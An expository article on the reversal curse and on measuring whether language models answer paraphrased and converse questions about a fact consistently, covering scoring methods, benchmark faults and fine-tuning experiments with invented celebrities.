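# Converse and consistency questions as tests of whether a language model holds a general representation of a fact

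## What converse and paraphrase questions are meant to show

Converse and paraphrased questions test how a language model stores a fact. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, and it answers a question by writing the answer as the continuation. A correct answer shows that the network holds something about the fact, but not in what form. The network may hold the fact in a form it can use to answer any question about it, or it may hold only a one-way link from one phrase to another. To find out which, a tester asks for the same fact in other words or in the reverse direction, and checks whether the answers agree.

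Take the fact that the mother of the actor Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A tester can ask for it in at least four ways:

- Who is Tom Cruise's mother?
- What is the name of the woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise?
- Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?
- Which of these men is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son: Tom Hanks, Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt or Matt Damon?

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, put the first and third questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which named the mother but not the son. Rewording seems to matter less. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found no significant effect of phrasing. All but one of the models did worse on the converse question when they had to produce the answer, and none did clearly worse when they only had to pick it from four options. So a model can get the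 first, second and fourth questions right and the third wrong.

### The fact and its inverse

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). The inverse relation, $r^{-1}$, connects the same two things in the opposite order. The inverse of "mother" is "child", so (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, child, Tom Cruise) states the same fact. Wang and Sun (2025) write in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a fact and its reverse contain the same piece of information.

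A forward question gives the subject $s$ and relation $r$ and asks for the object $o$, following the order in which the model learned the fact. A converse question, which many papers call the reverse question, gives $o$ and the inverse relation $r^{-1}$ and asks for $s$. Questions are equivalent if the same fact determines their correct answers, so equivalent questions include paraphrases and converses.

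Papers often shorten a fact and its converse to "A is B" and "B is A", which is handy but a little misleading. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, warn that exchanging the two names does not always give a valid converse. For example, exchanging the names in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false. A converse question can also have more right answers than the forward one. Tom Cruise has one mother, but a mother may have several children. Berglund and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 each question about a parent's child ten times, because it might name a sibling.

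Which direction counts as forward depends on the model's training text. Experimenters control that text when they invent the facts, but have to guess at it when the facts are real. Calderon and colleagues treat whichever entity comes first in the Wikipedia text as the subject, and Berglund and colleagues suppose that training text seldom mentions a celebrity's parent before the celebrity.

### In the weights and in context

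GPT-4 is an autoregressive model, as are most large language models. It generates text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives a text $x_1 x_2 \dots x_L$ the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so that each token depends only on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to make each next token of the training text more probable. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore makes her name more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is". Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, state the consequence in general form: text in which $a$ comes before $b$ raises $p(b \mid a)$ and guarantees nothing about $p(a \mid b)$.

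Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities by $p(a \mid b) = p(b \mid a)\,p(a)/p(b)$. But to use this relation to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, someone would have to run the model on "X's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" for every candidate X and compare the results. A model asked for her son computes the next token from its weights without making this search, and training on the sentence about Tom Cruise may have changed nothing that affects what follows her name.

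Jeon and colleagues, building on an earlier proof, prove this for an autoregressive model with a single layer. Such a model's learned weights amount to a matrix $Y$, whose entry $Y_{B,A}$ measures how strongly the token A supports B as the next token. Training on the sequence "A B" raises $Y_{B,A}$ above the entries for other tokens that could follow A, until the probability of B after A approaches 1. The entry for the other direction, $Y_{A,B}$, starts at zero and receives no update, so the probability of A after B stays at $1/|V|$, the chance level for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) similarly proves that after training on forward facts alone, the block of weights that would hold the converse associations is zero. Both proofs concern simplified models, though full-size ones behave much the same way.

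The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. Berglund and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on facts about invented people. In 2026, Jeon and colleagues still found it in Qwen-3.5-4B, a reasoning-oriented model. After training in the parent-to-child direction, the model correctly answered 99% of forward questions and 3% of converse ones.

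The curse affects facts in the weights, which the model learned during training. It nearly disappears for facts in context, which are stated in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues wrote statements about invented people into the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for them in the other order. GPT-3 models of four sizes were right at least 96% of the time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same kind of invented celebrities. The model answered converse questions nearly perfectly when the whole training set was in its prompt, but scored near zero after plain fine-tuning on that set.

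An inability to invert relations therefore cannot explain the failure. A prompt that contains the forward statement tests whether the model can use a statement it reads, not how its weights store the fact. This distinction is less clear for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because it can write down a remembered forward fact and then invert it in its own context. To do so, however, it must first think of Tom Cruise, whom the question does not mention.

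### Four accounts of what the network holds

Researchers disagree about how much a model must get right before it counts as knowing a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes the common practice of crediting a model with a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and asks whether the model should also have to complete every paraphrase and get related facts right. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) argues that agreement across paraphrases distinguishes a fact the model has abstracted from its wording from a statement it has memorised. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) include all rewordings of a question in their definition of knowledge, but all of these start from the subject of the fact.

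Converse questions test whether a model has a general representation of a fact, here called a shared record, which it can use to answer questions from either side and in any wording. The alternative is a direction-specific record, an association that lets the model answer questions from one side only. Paraphrases alone cannot distinguish the two, since a model with a direction-specific record could answer every rewording of "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and still be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

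If the network has a shared record of a fact, it uses that record to answer both the forward and the converse question. For each fact, it should therefore get both questions right or both wrong, and a change to the record should change both answers.

A model could also answer both questions correctly by using two separate entries, one leading from Tom Cruise to his mother and the other from her to him, perhaps because the training text contained both orders. The entries can differ in strength, and one can change without the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internals of models that had learned to pass converse tests, and its measurements favour two entries. Some models can form both entries from a single sentence, because they train by hiding words anywhere in it and predicting them from the words on both sides. In the one-layer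 version that Jeon and colleagues analyse, hiding A in "A is B" strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, and by the same argument hiding B strengthens $Y_{B,A}$.

If a network stores the fact as one direction-specific record, it has only the link from Tom Cruise to his mother. It can answer forward questions in any wording, but it does no better than chance on converse questions. Even the probability it gives the correct name on converse questions should be no higher than for a random name, which is what Berglund and colleagues observed in their fine-tuned models. Wang and Sun conjecture that this might happen because a network's lower layers represent a person mentioned in the input, its upper layers represent a person it is about to name, and nothing forces it to bind the two representations as the same person.

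The remaining possibility is that the model has a shared record of the fact but fails to retrieve it for some questions. Failure then depends on how the question is asked, so a different lead-in, more surrounding text or a list of options might bring out an answer that the bare converse question does not. Calderon and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way.

| What the network holds | Forward answer correct | Converse answer correct | Converse answer wrong |
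|---|---|---|---|
| A shared record | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Two direction-specific records | fits | fits | fits if the converse record is too weak |
| One direction-specific record | fits | fits only through a guess or a detour | fits |
| A shared record that some questions fail to reach | fits | fits if this question reaches it | fits |

A correct forward answer doesn't rule out any of the possibilities in the table. A correct converse answer is evidence against a single direction-specific record only if the tester has excluded indirect routes to the answer, which do occur. Lampinen and colleagues found that models answered converse questions at above-chance rates after fine-tuning alone when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Their explanation is that a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings,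 and can use it to connect eagles to birds without inverting the original statement.

Multiple-choice questions may allow a shortcut. The options put the name "Tom Cruise" into the prompt, so a model with only the forward link could in principle try each option and see which one leads to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Calderon and colleagues take success on such questions as a sign that models hold the association in both directions, but the strength of that inference depends on how well this shortcut can be ruled out.

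### Storing a fact and reaching it

The distinction between a fact that was never stored and one that is stored but not retrieved comes from the psychology of memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of words, grouped under category names, to 929 high-school students. Half of the students then had the category names in front of them while recalling the words, and half had a blank sheet. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with the names recalled on average 19.8 more words, a gain of 126%. Both groups had learned the list under the same conditions, so the students with blank sheets must have stored many words that they could not find. Tulving and Pearlstone avoided multiple choice as evidence for this, since recognizing an item may require less stored information than reproducing all of it.

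Calderon and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, using the image in their title. A model that cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may have an "empty shelf", meaning training never stored the fact, or a "lost key", meaning the fact is stored but the question does not retrieve it. They test for storage by having the model complete the fact in the context of the original Wikipedia passage. Success shows that the model has stored something, but not that both directions share one record, because a direction-specific record would complete the passage equally well. The loose description "stored but not reached" therefore covers two different networks: one with a shared record that the converse question fails to retrieve, and one with a direction-specific record that the converse question cannot use.

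In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect such one-sided storage. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns what helps it predict that text. The answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" follows from the sentence, but the model doesn't need it to make the prediction. They argue that learning in the weights generally fails to prepare a model to use information later in ways that the training step didn't require.

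The same question arises in human memory. Psychologists have tried for decades to settle whether memorising a pair of words creates one two-way association or two one-way links. Most experiments compared average recall in the two directions and found it about equal. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, showed that equal averages fit both accounts, since two independent links of the same average strength would also produce them. The accounts differ in whether recalling a particular pair forward predicts recalling it backward. The correlation should be 1 for a single association and 0 for independent links, and in his experiment it was close to 1.

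Better performance in one direction can be a misleading sign of how a fact is stored. Kahana describes a 1970 experiment by Waugh in which people practised word pairs in one direction until they were fast, then slowed almost to their starting speed when the direction changed. Waugh suggested that the memory itself may be symmetrical and that practice had sped up its use in only one direction.

Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, tested recall of word pairs up to eight times each, switching direction every time and showing the correct answer after each attempt. Practice in one direction improved recall in the other for unrelated words such as "baker" and "mountain", but for related words such as "hunter" and "forest" it helped only the direction practised, which suggests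 a separate link for each direction.

Scoring facts one by one is also easy with language models, but the correlation between answers to a question and its converse is harder to interpret, because some facts appear in the training text far more often than others. A fact that appears thousands of times in both orders will leave two strong records, and a rare fact will leave two weak ones. A model could therefore tend to get both questions right or both wrong even if the two records were separate.

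## Writing equivalent questions and scoring the answers

Comparing a model's answers to two questions is informative only if the same fact determines both answers. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of the question, or a converse question has several right answers, a model that has fully learned the fact can still give answers that seem to conflict. Testers therefore have to check the questions before interpreting the answers. They also have to choose a scoring method, and the common methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

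### Which converses are valid

Replacing a relation $R$ with its inverse and exchanging the two names always gives an equivalent statement:

$$a\,R\,b \iff b\,R^{-1}\,a.$$

Jeon and colleagues accept a reverse question as valid if its answer follows from the forward fact. "Which country has Paris as its capital?" meets this condition for a model trained on "The capital of France is Paris".

A conditional statement, however, can be true when its converse is false. "If an animal is an eagle, it is a bird" is true, but "if an animal is a bird, it is an eagle" is false, because sparrows are also birds. The shorthand "A is B" doesn't show this difference, because English uses "is" both to describe one thing in two ways, as in "Paris is the capital of France", and to place one class inside a larger one, as in "An eagle is a bird". Only the first kind of statement is sure to stay true when reversed.

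| Statement | Example | Equivalent to "X implies Y"? |
|---|---|---|
| not Y implies not X | An animal that is not a bird is not an eagle | yes |
| Y implies X | An animal that is a bird is an eagle | no |
| not X implies not Y | An animal that is not an eagle is not a bird | no |

An equivalent question about a rule must therefore use the contrapositive, the first form in the table. A model that rejects either of the other two forms is reasoning correctly and does not have the reversal curse.

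A model can also pass a converse test by association alone. If it has learned only that the names Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer go together, it will answer "Tom Cruise" when asked for her son, but it may give the same answer when asked for her mother. A converse test needs control questions like the second, where the associated name is wrong. Such controls also matter when researchers try to fix the reversal curse by training on reversed sentences, since the model might learn to reverse every statement and conclude from "an eagle is a bird" that a bird is an eagle.

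A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so if Greece borders Albania, Albania borders Greece. A tester can swap the names and leave every other word alone, so an unfamiliar phrase for the inverse relation can't cause a failure. But a model with only an undirected association between the two names will pass. Training text is also likely to contain both orders, which would let a model pass by storing each order as a separate fact.

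### One right answer or many

Some converse questions have more than one right answer. A mother may have several children, and far more people share a date of birth. Tom Cruise was born on 3 July 1962, but a model asked "Who was born on 3 July 1962?" can correctly name someone else. A tester who accepts only Tom Cruise will mark such answers as failures, but if the tester accepts anyone born that day, the model can pass by using a different fact.

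When a question has several right answers, two different replies are not evidence of inconsistency. For this reason, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested only the forward direction of relations in which many subjects can share one object.

There are several ways round the problem, each with a cost:

- The tester can use one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, or invent facts in which no two people share a description. This restricts the test to a small part of what models know.
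- The tester can add a detail that singles out one person, as in "Which star of *Top Gun* was born on 3 July 1962?" The model might then answer from the film alone.
- The tester can ask repeatedly, as Berglund and colleagues did, and look for the expected name among the answers. A name that appears once in ten tries is weaker evidence than one that appears every time.
- The tester can compare the probability the model gives to "Tom Cruise" with the probability it gives to people born on other days. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and famous names may score highly whatever the date.

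### Yes/no questions, negation and emphasis

The yes-or-no question "Was Tom Cruise born on 3 July 1962?" has a single right answer, however many people share the date. But guessing succeeds half the time, and a model that always says "yes" gets every true statement right, so testers pair true statements with false ones.

The false statement has to conflict with the fact being tested. "Is Meryl Streep Tom Cruise's mother?" works because he has only one mother, so the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is his mother rules out anyone else. "Does Greece border Bulgaria?" doesn't test the fact that Greece borders Albania, because both statements are true and neither implies the other. Even a well-matched yes/no question names both people, so it tests whether the model recognises their relationship, not whether it can produce one name when given the other.

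Negating a question reverses its correct answer, so the scorer has to account for this when comparing replies. Negated questions are a good way to detect a model that always says "yes", because it will agree with both a statement and its negation, whereas its answers to a yes/no question and its converse will match. Elazar and colleagues mention earlier work in which models tended to generate both a fact and its negation. But a failure on the negated form is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may know the fact and mishandle the word "not".

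Rewording a question about the same fact can change which answers are correct. The painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh, so the answer to "In which city did Anne Redpath die?" is "Edinburgh", but "Where did Anne Redpath die?" also allows "in Scotland" or "at home". "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" is broader than "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" because it can also be answered with her profession. A tester who treats the broader questions as equivalent to the narrower ones will find disagreements unrelated to how the model stores the fact.

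### ParaRel and its faults

Tests of factual consistency across paraphrases go back to ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. It is a collection of sentences with a blank for the object, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". A consistent model fills both blanks with the same television network, even if that network is wrong. The collection has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation.

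The researchers started with patterns from two existing sets and discarded incorrect paraphrases. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, and added more patterns by hand. Two more experts corrected the result. Graduate students then judged 156 supposed paraphrases and 61 controls that had a different meaning. They agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls.

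To measure consistency, Elazar and colleagues kept the 31 relations that allow only one object per subject and had each model choose from a list of the relation's possible objects, which makes the task easier. BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in missing words, answered correctly for 48.1% of facts in the standard wording and for 29.5% across all wordings of the same fact. Its answers to two wordings of the same fact agreed 61.1% of the time.

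Some of that disagreement comes from the questions. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, went through the collection and found several kinds of fault:

- Some subjects had more than one "only" answer. The data gave both Sony and Nintendo as producer of the SNES-CD, a games console. For the relation "official language", 280 of 900 entries were duplicates.
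- In 12 relations the answer options overlapped. A model could choose between Glasgow and Scotland as a birthplace, or between biology and science as a field of work, and only one of the two counted as correct.
- Some patterns produced awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh".
- In 9 relations the subject often gave the answer away, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia".

The last three faults affected measured consistency in every model tested. Elazar and colleagues defined a city and its country as compatible answers, but a program that compares strings counts "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as a disagreement.

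Hagström and colleagues removed the duplicates, which left 30 relations and 21,830 facts. Meta's LLaMA models then gave matching answers on 67% of pairs at 7 billion parameters (weights) and on 71% at 65 billion. The largest model answered correctly for 75% of facts in the standard wording, but for only 43% in every wording. The data still included the overlapping options and awkward sentences, so these figures somewhat overstate how inconsistent the models were.

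### How paraphrases drift in meaning

Researchers now usually have a language model write the paraphrases, which is quick but can change the question's meaning. In an example from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the original question asked for a person's nationality (the answer was "American"), but the paraphrase asked for the person's ethnic background. A model may correctly give different answers to these two questions.

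The paper measured the effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents. Llama-3.1-70B paraphrased the questions in two ways, once after being shown the correct answer and told to preserve it, and once without the answer or that instruction. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered all the questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The score was exact match, the percentage of replies identical to the reference answer.

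| Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Originals | 37.0% |
| Paraphrases written with the correct answer in view | 36.4% |
| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4% |

Most of the almost ten-point drop on the last set came from the paraphrases themselves, but a tester who had used only that set could easily have concluded that rewording lowers the model's score by that much.

Showing the answer to the paraphrasing model does not guarantee that the new question is equivalent to the original. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" have the same answer but depend on different facts. The paraphrasing model could also include a hint in the question, although the paper found no case in which it revealed the answer. Two sets of questions can have the same average difficulty even if many pairs differ in meaning.

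The choice of paraphrasing model matters a great deal, and a high rate of preserving meaning is reassuring only if the model also changes the wording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, had several models rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. The share that passed ranged from 65% for Qwen2.5-3B to 99% for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B did so well mainly by changing very little. Its paraphrases scored 0.48 for diversity, while DeepSeek-V3's scored 0.88 and 96% of them passed.

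Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tried to exclude both problems with a series of filters. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions, for example by reordering clauses or using a casual tone, and dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same thing, and a second model checked that each entailed the other. This last check is suitable because logical equivalence means entailment in both directions, even if a model applies it imperfectly.

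Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA. The GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases each on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. How much this matters depends on how the answers are scored.

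### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose a tester asks about each of $N$ facts in $n$ wordings. Let $a_{ij}$ be the model's answer to wording $j$ of fact $i$, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Four scores are commonly used.

**Mean accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct:

$$\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}.$$

**The all-correct rate** is the share of facts the model gets right in every wording:

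$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}.$$

**The any-correct rate** is the share of facts it gets right in at least one wording:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-c_{ij})\Bigr).$$

**Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs of wordings to which the model gives the same answer, correct or not:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a_{ik}].$$

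For example, a model might be asked about 100 facts in five wordings each, which gives ten pairs of wordings per fact. It gets 60 facts right in all five wordings. It gets another 20 right in three wordings and gives the same wrong answer in the other two. For each of the remaining 20, it gives the same wrong answer in all five.

| Number of facts | Correct answers per fact (of 5) | Agreeing pairs per fact (of 10) |
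|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

In the middle row, the three correct answers form three agreeing pairs and the two wrong ones form one more. The scores are:

- mean accuracy: $(60 \times 5 + 20 \times 3)/500 = 72\%$
- all-correct rate: $60/100 = 60\%$
- any-correct rate: $(60+20)/100 = 80\%$
- pairwise agreement: $(60 \times 10 + 20 \times 4 + 20 \times 10)/1000 = 88\%$

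Mean accuracy alone is a poor measure of consistency. If the model had a 72% chance of being right on each of the five wordings, independently of the others, its all-correct rate would be only $0.72^5 \approx 19\%$ and its any-correct rate would be nearly 100%. If it instead got 72 facts right in every wording and 28 wrong in every wording, both rates would be 72%. The model in the example is much closer to the second case, so its successes depend mostly on the fact and only partly on the wording.

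The all-correct and any-correct rates also depend on how many wordings the tester uses. Adding a wording can only lower the all-correct rate and raise the any-correct rate. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly would have an all-correct rate of 90% on a relation with two patterns and 36% on one with twenty, and ParaRel contains relations of both sizes. A single faulty paraphrase is enough to make a fact count as failed, even if the model answers every other wording correctly. Extra wordings inflate the any-correct rate because each one gives the model another chance to guess. Five independent guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time.

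A more basic problem with pairwise agreement is that a model can score well by repeating its mistakes. In the example, the 20 facts that the model always gets wrong contribute 200 of the 880 agreeing pairs. Suppose the model now learns to answer three of the five wordings correctly for each of these facts, and keeps its old answer for the other two. Its mean accuracy rises from 72% to 84% and its any-correct rate reaches 100%, but its agreement falls from 88% to 76%.

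A baseline from Elazar and colleagues shows the same thing. It ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation, so its agreement is 100%, far above BERT-large's, but its accuracy is 23.1%. Training can move a capable model partway toward this combination of high consistency and low accuracy. *Group Similarity Rewards* trained Llama-3.1-8B to give similar answers to paraphrases as well as correct ones. On MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-step questions, a judging model then rated 72% of answer pairs consistent, up from 48%, while the share of replies containing the correct answer rose only from 12% to 25%.

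A forward question and its converse have different correct answers, so the tester can't simply check whether the two answers match. The tester can instead check whether both are correct. Another method is to ask for Tom Cruise's mother, then ask for the son of whomever the model names, and check whether the model answers "Tom Cruise". This can reveal an inconsistency even when the first answer is wrong.

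### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues applied scores of this kind to 13 models, from Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They randomly selected questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA (hard questions with short factual answers), 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 (competition problems). The models answered without random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the change in wording. Faghih and colleagues reported accuracy and a mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings.

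Average accuracy across all wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Individual answers were much less stable, with mismatch rates of up to 23%.

The smallest Qwen-3 model had the highest mismatch rate, 23.3% on MATH-500. Of the 129 problems in its results, 18 went from right to wrong when scored by the majority of wordings instead of the original, and 12 went from wrong to right. These changes mostly canceled out, so accuracy fell by only 4.7 points. Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on recall, but many single answers could still have changed there too, as long as gains and losses balanced.

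On the two factual benchmarks, models could decline to answer, so the mismatch rate also counts switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy did not change. The reported rates imply that it went from a right answer to a wrong answer or none on 22 of the 385 questions, and the other way on another 22. The remaining 45 mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

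For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the scores spread out as follows:

| Score | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 38.3% |
| Mean accuracy over wordings | 37.4% |
| All-correct rate | 25.0% |
| Any-correct rate | 49.2% |

Faghih and colleagues treat the any-correct rate as an estimate of what the model knows but does not always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write the answer itself. This argument is persuasive when the answer is an unusual name, but less so when there are few plausible answers, as with a nationality.

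The number of correct answers also depends on how willing a model is to answer. In a further experiment, models wrote their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions, and six of seven gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far less often. It got a smaller share of the questions it attempted right than before.

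Faulty paraphrases account for some of the instability, especially in strong models. When GPT-5 also had to approve every GSM8K paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It hardly changed for Llama-3 8B, going from 13.7% to 13.1%. So weaker models do change their answers when only the wording changes. These mathematics results don't bear directly on how models store facts, though, because each problem states the facts the model needs.

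Yu and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model with a reward for questions that kept their meaning but led another model to answer wrongly. They tested GPT-5 on 5,437 simple factual questions that it had answered correctly in their original form. It answered 9.9% of them wrongly when given one paraphrase, and 26.0% wrongly for at least one of five paraphrases. If failures on different paraphrases were independent, the second figure would be about 41%, so the failures seem to concentrate on a minority of the facts.

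These rates come from a search for weak points, so ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer errors. The training also rewards any change of meaning that the judging model fails to detect, which may inflate the rates.

### Consistency across neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

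To predict which answers would survive this kind of pressure, they collected 2,000 facts and wrote an average of 7.8 neighbouring yes/no or multiple-choice questions for each. These questions test whether the model knows other things about the person, place or object that is the correct answer to the original question. They aren't equivalent to that question, because the original fact doesn't determine their answers.

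If $\hat p^*$ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ is the same share for neighbouring question $i$ of $m$, the score is

$$S = \hat p^* \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

Because the score multiplies the shares, one weak neighbour can change it drastically. With eight neighbours and ten attempts at each, a model that fails one neighbouring question every time scores zero, however well it does on the rest. If it gets that question right once in ten attempts and the others right every time, it scores 0.75.

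In one of their cases, the model was asked in which city in Waldo County a Maine railway began. It always answered Belfast, which is correct. But when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a passage that placed a different town, Burnham Junction, in Waldo County, it answered the railway question with that town instead.

The researchers ranked the facts that each model had always answered correctly, and compared the top and bottom 35% by neighbour score. With one misleading contribution from other agents in the prompt, accuracy fell as follows:

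| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a model holds a fact more firmly when it also holds the surrounding facts. But the high-scoring facts were also better known. DeepSeek-V3 rated their popularity at a median of about 7 on a ten-point scale, against about 4 for the low-scoring facts. A model may keep its answer when contradicted simply because the fact appeared often in its training text, whether the model stores that fact in one record or in several.

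## Teaching a model a new fact in one direction and asking for the converse

A tester can rarely tell whether the training text already stated a real fact in both orders. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided internet text because it may already contain the test question or an equivalent one. If the tester makes up a person and writes every sentence about them, a correct answer to the converse question can only come from the forward sentences or from a guess.

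### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit only one person. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the pairs at random into three sets of 30 facts:

- In the first set, the name always came before the description.
- In the second, the description always came before the name.
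- In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents.

They included 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short documents. The paraphrases never changed the order. The researchers included the third set only to show the model that facts of this kind can appear in either order, and did not test the model on it.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and asked about the first two sets in both directions, using prompts whose wording did not appear in training. A name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description, so the fairest comparison keeps the type of answer the same and changes only the training order. The largest model's exact-match scores were:

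| What the model had to produce | Facts trained in the order of the question | Facts trained in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| The name, given the description | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| The description, given the name | 50.0% | 0.1% |

A score of 0.0% on names is worse than chance, since a model that picked at random from the 30 names in the right set would be correct 3.3% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Whatever the description, their fine-tuned model favored names it had learned to produce as answers in training, and the correct names were never among them. Exact match could therefore miss a weak link from a description to the right name, because a strong tendency to give other names would hide it.

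Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to help the models generalise, and none worked. They varied the training settings, switched to Meta's Llama-1, and enlarged the data to 100 facts per set with 100 paraphrases each. After training on the larger data, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the correct name 99.9% of the time in the trained order and 0.0% in the reverse order.

### What the probability test can exclude

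To look for a weak link, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability a model gave to the correct name after a description with the log-probability it gave to a randomly chosen wrong name. They trained each of the four model sizes three times, which gave 12 comparisons of 30 pairs each. None showed a statistically significant difference. The lowest t-test p-value was 0.07, and in that run the wrong names were more probable.

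A sample of 30 pairs can't show that the two probabilities are equal. In the run most favourable to the correct names, their log-probability averaged 0.28 higher than that of random names, with a p-value of 0.62, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.4 for the true difference. Since $e^{1.4} \approx 4$, the test could have missed a weak link that typically made the correct name four times as probable as a random one. But the correct name's average log-probability in that run was −10.87, a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so even a fourfold advantage would be far too small for the model to answer the question.

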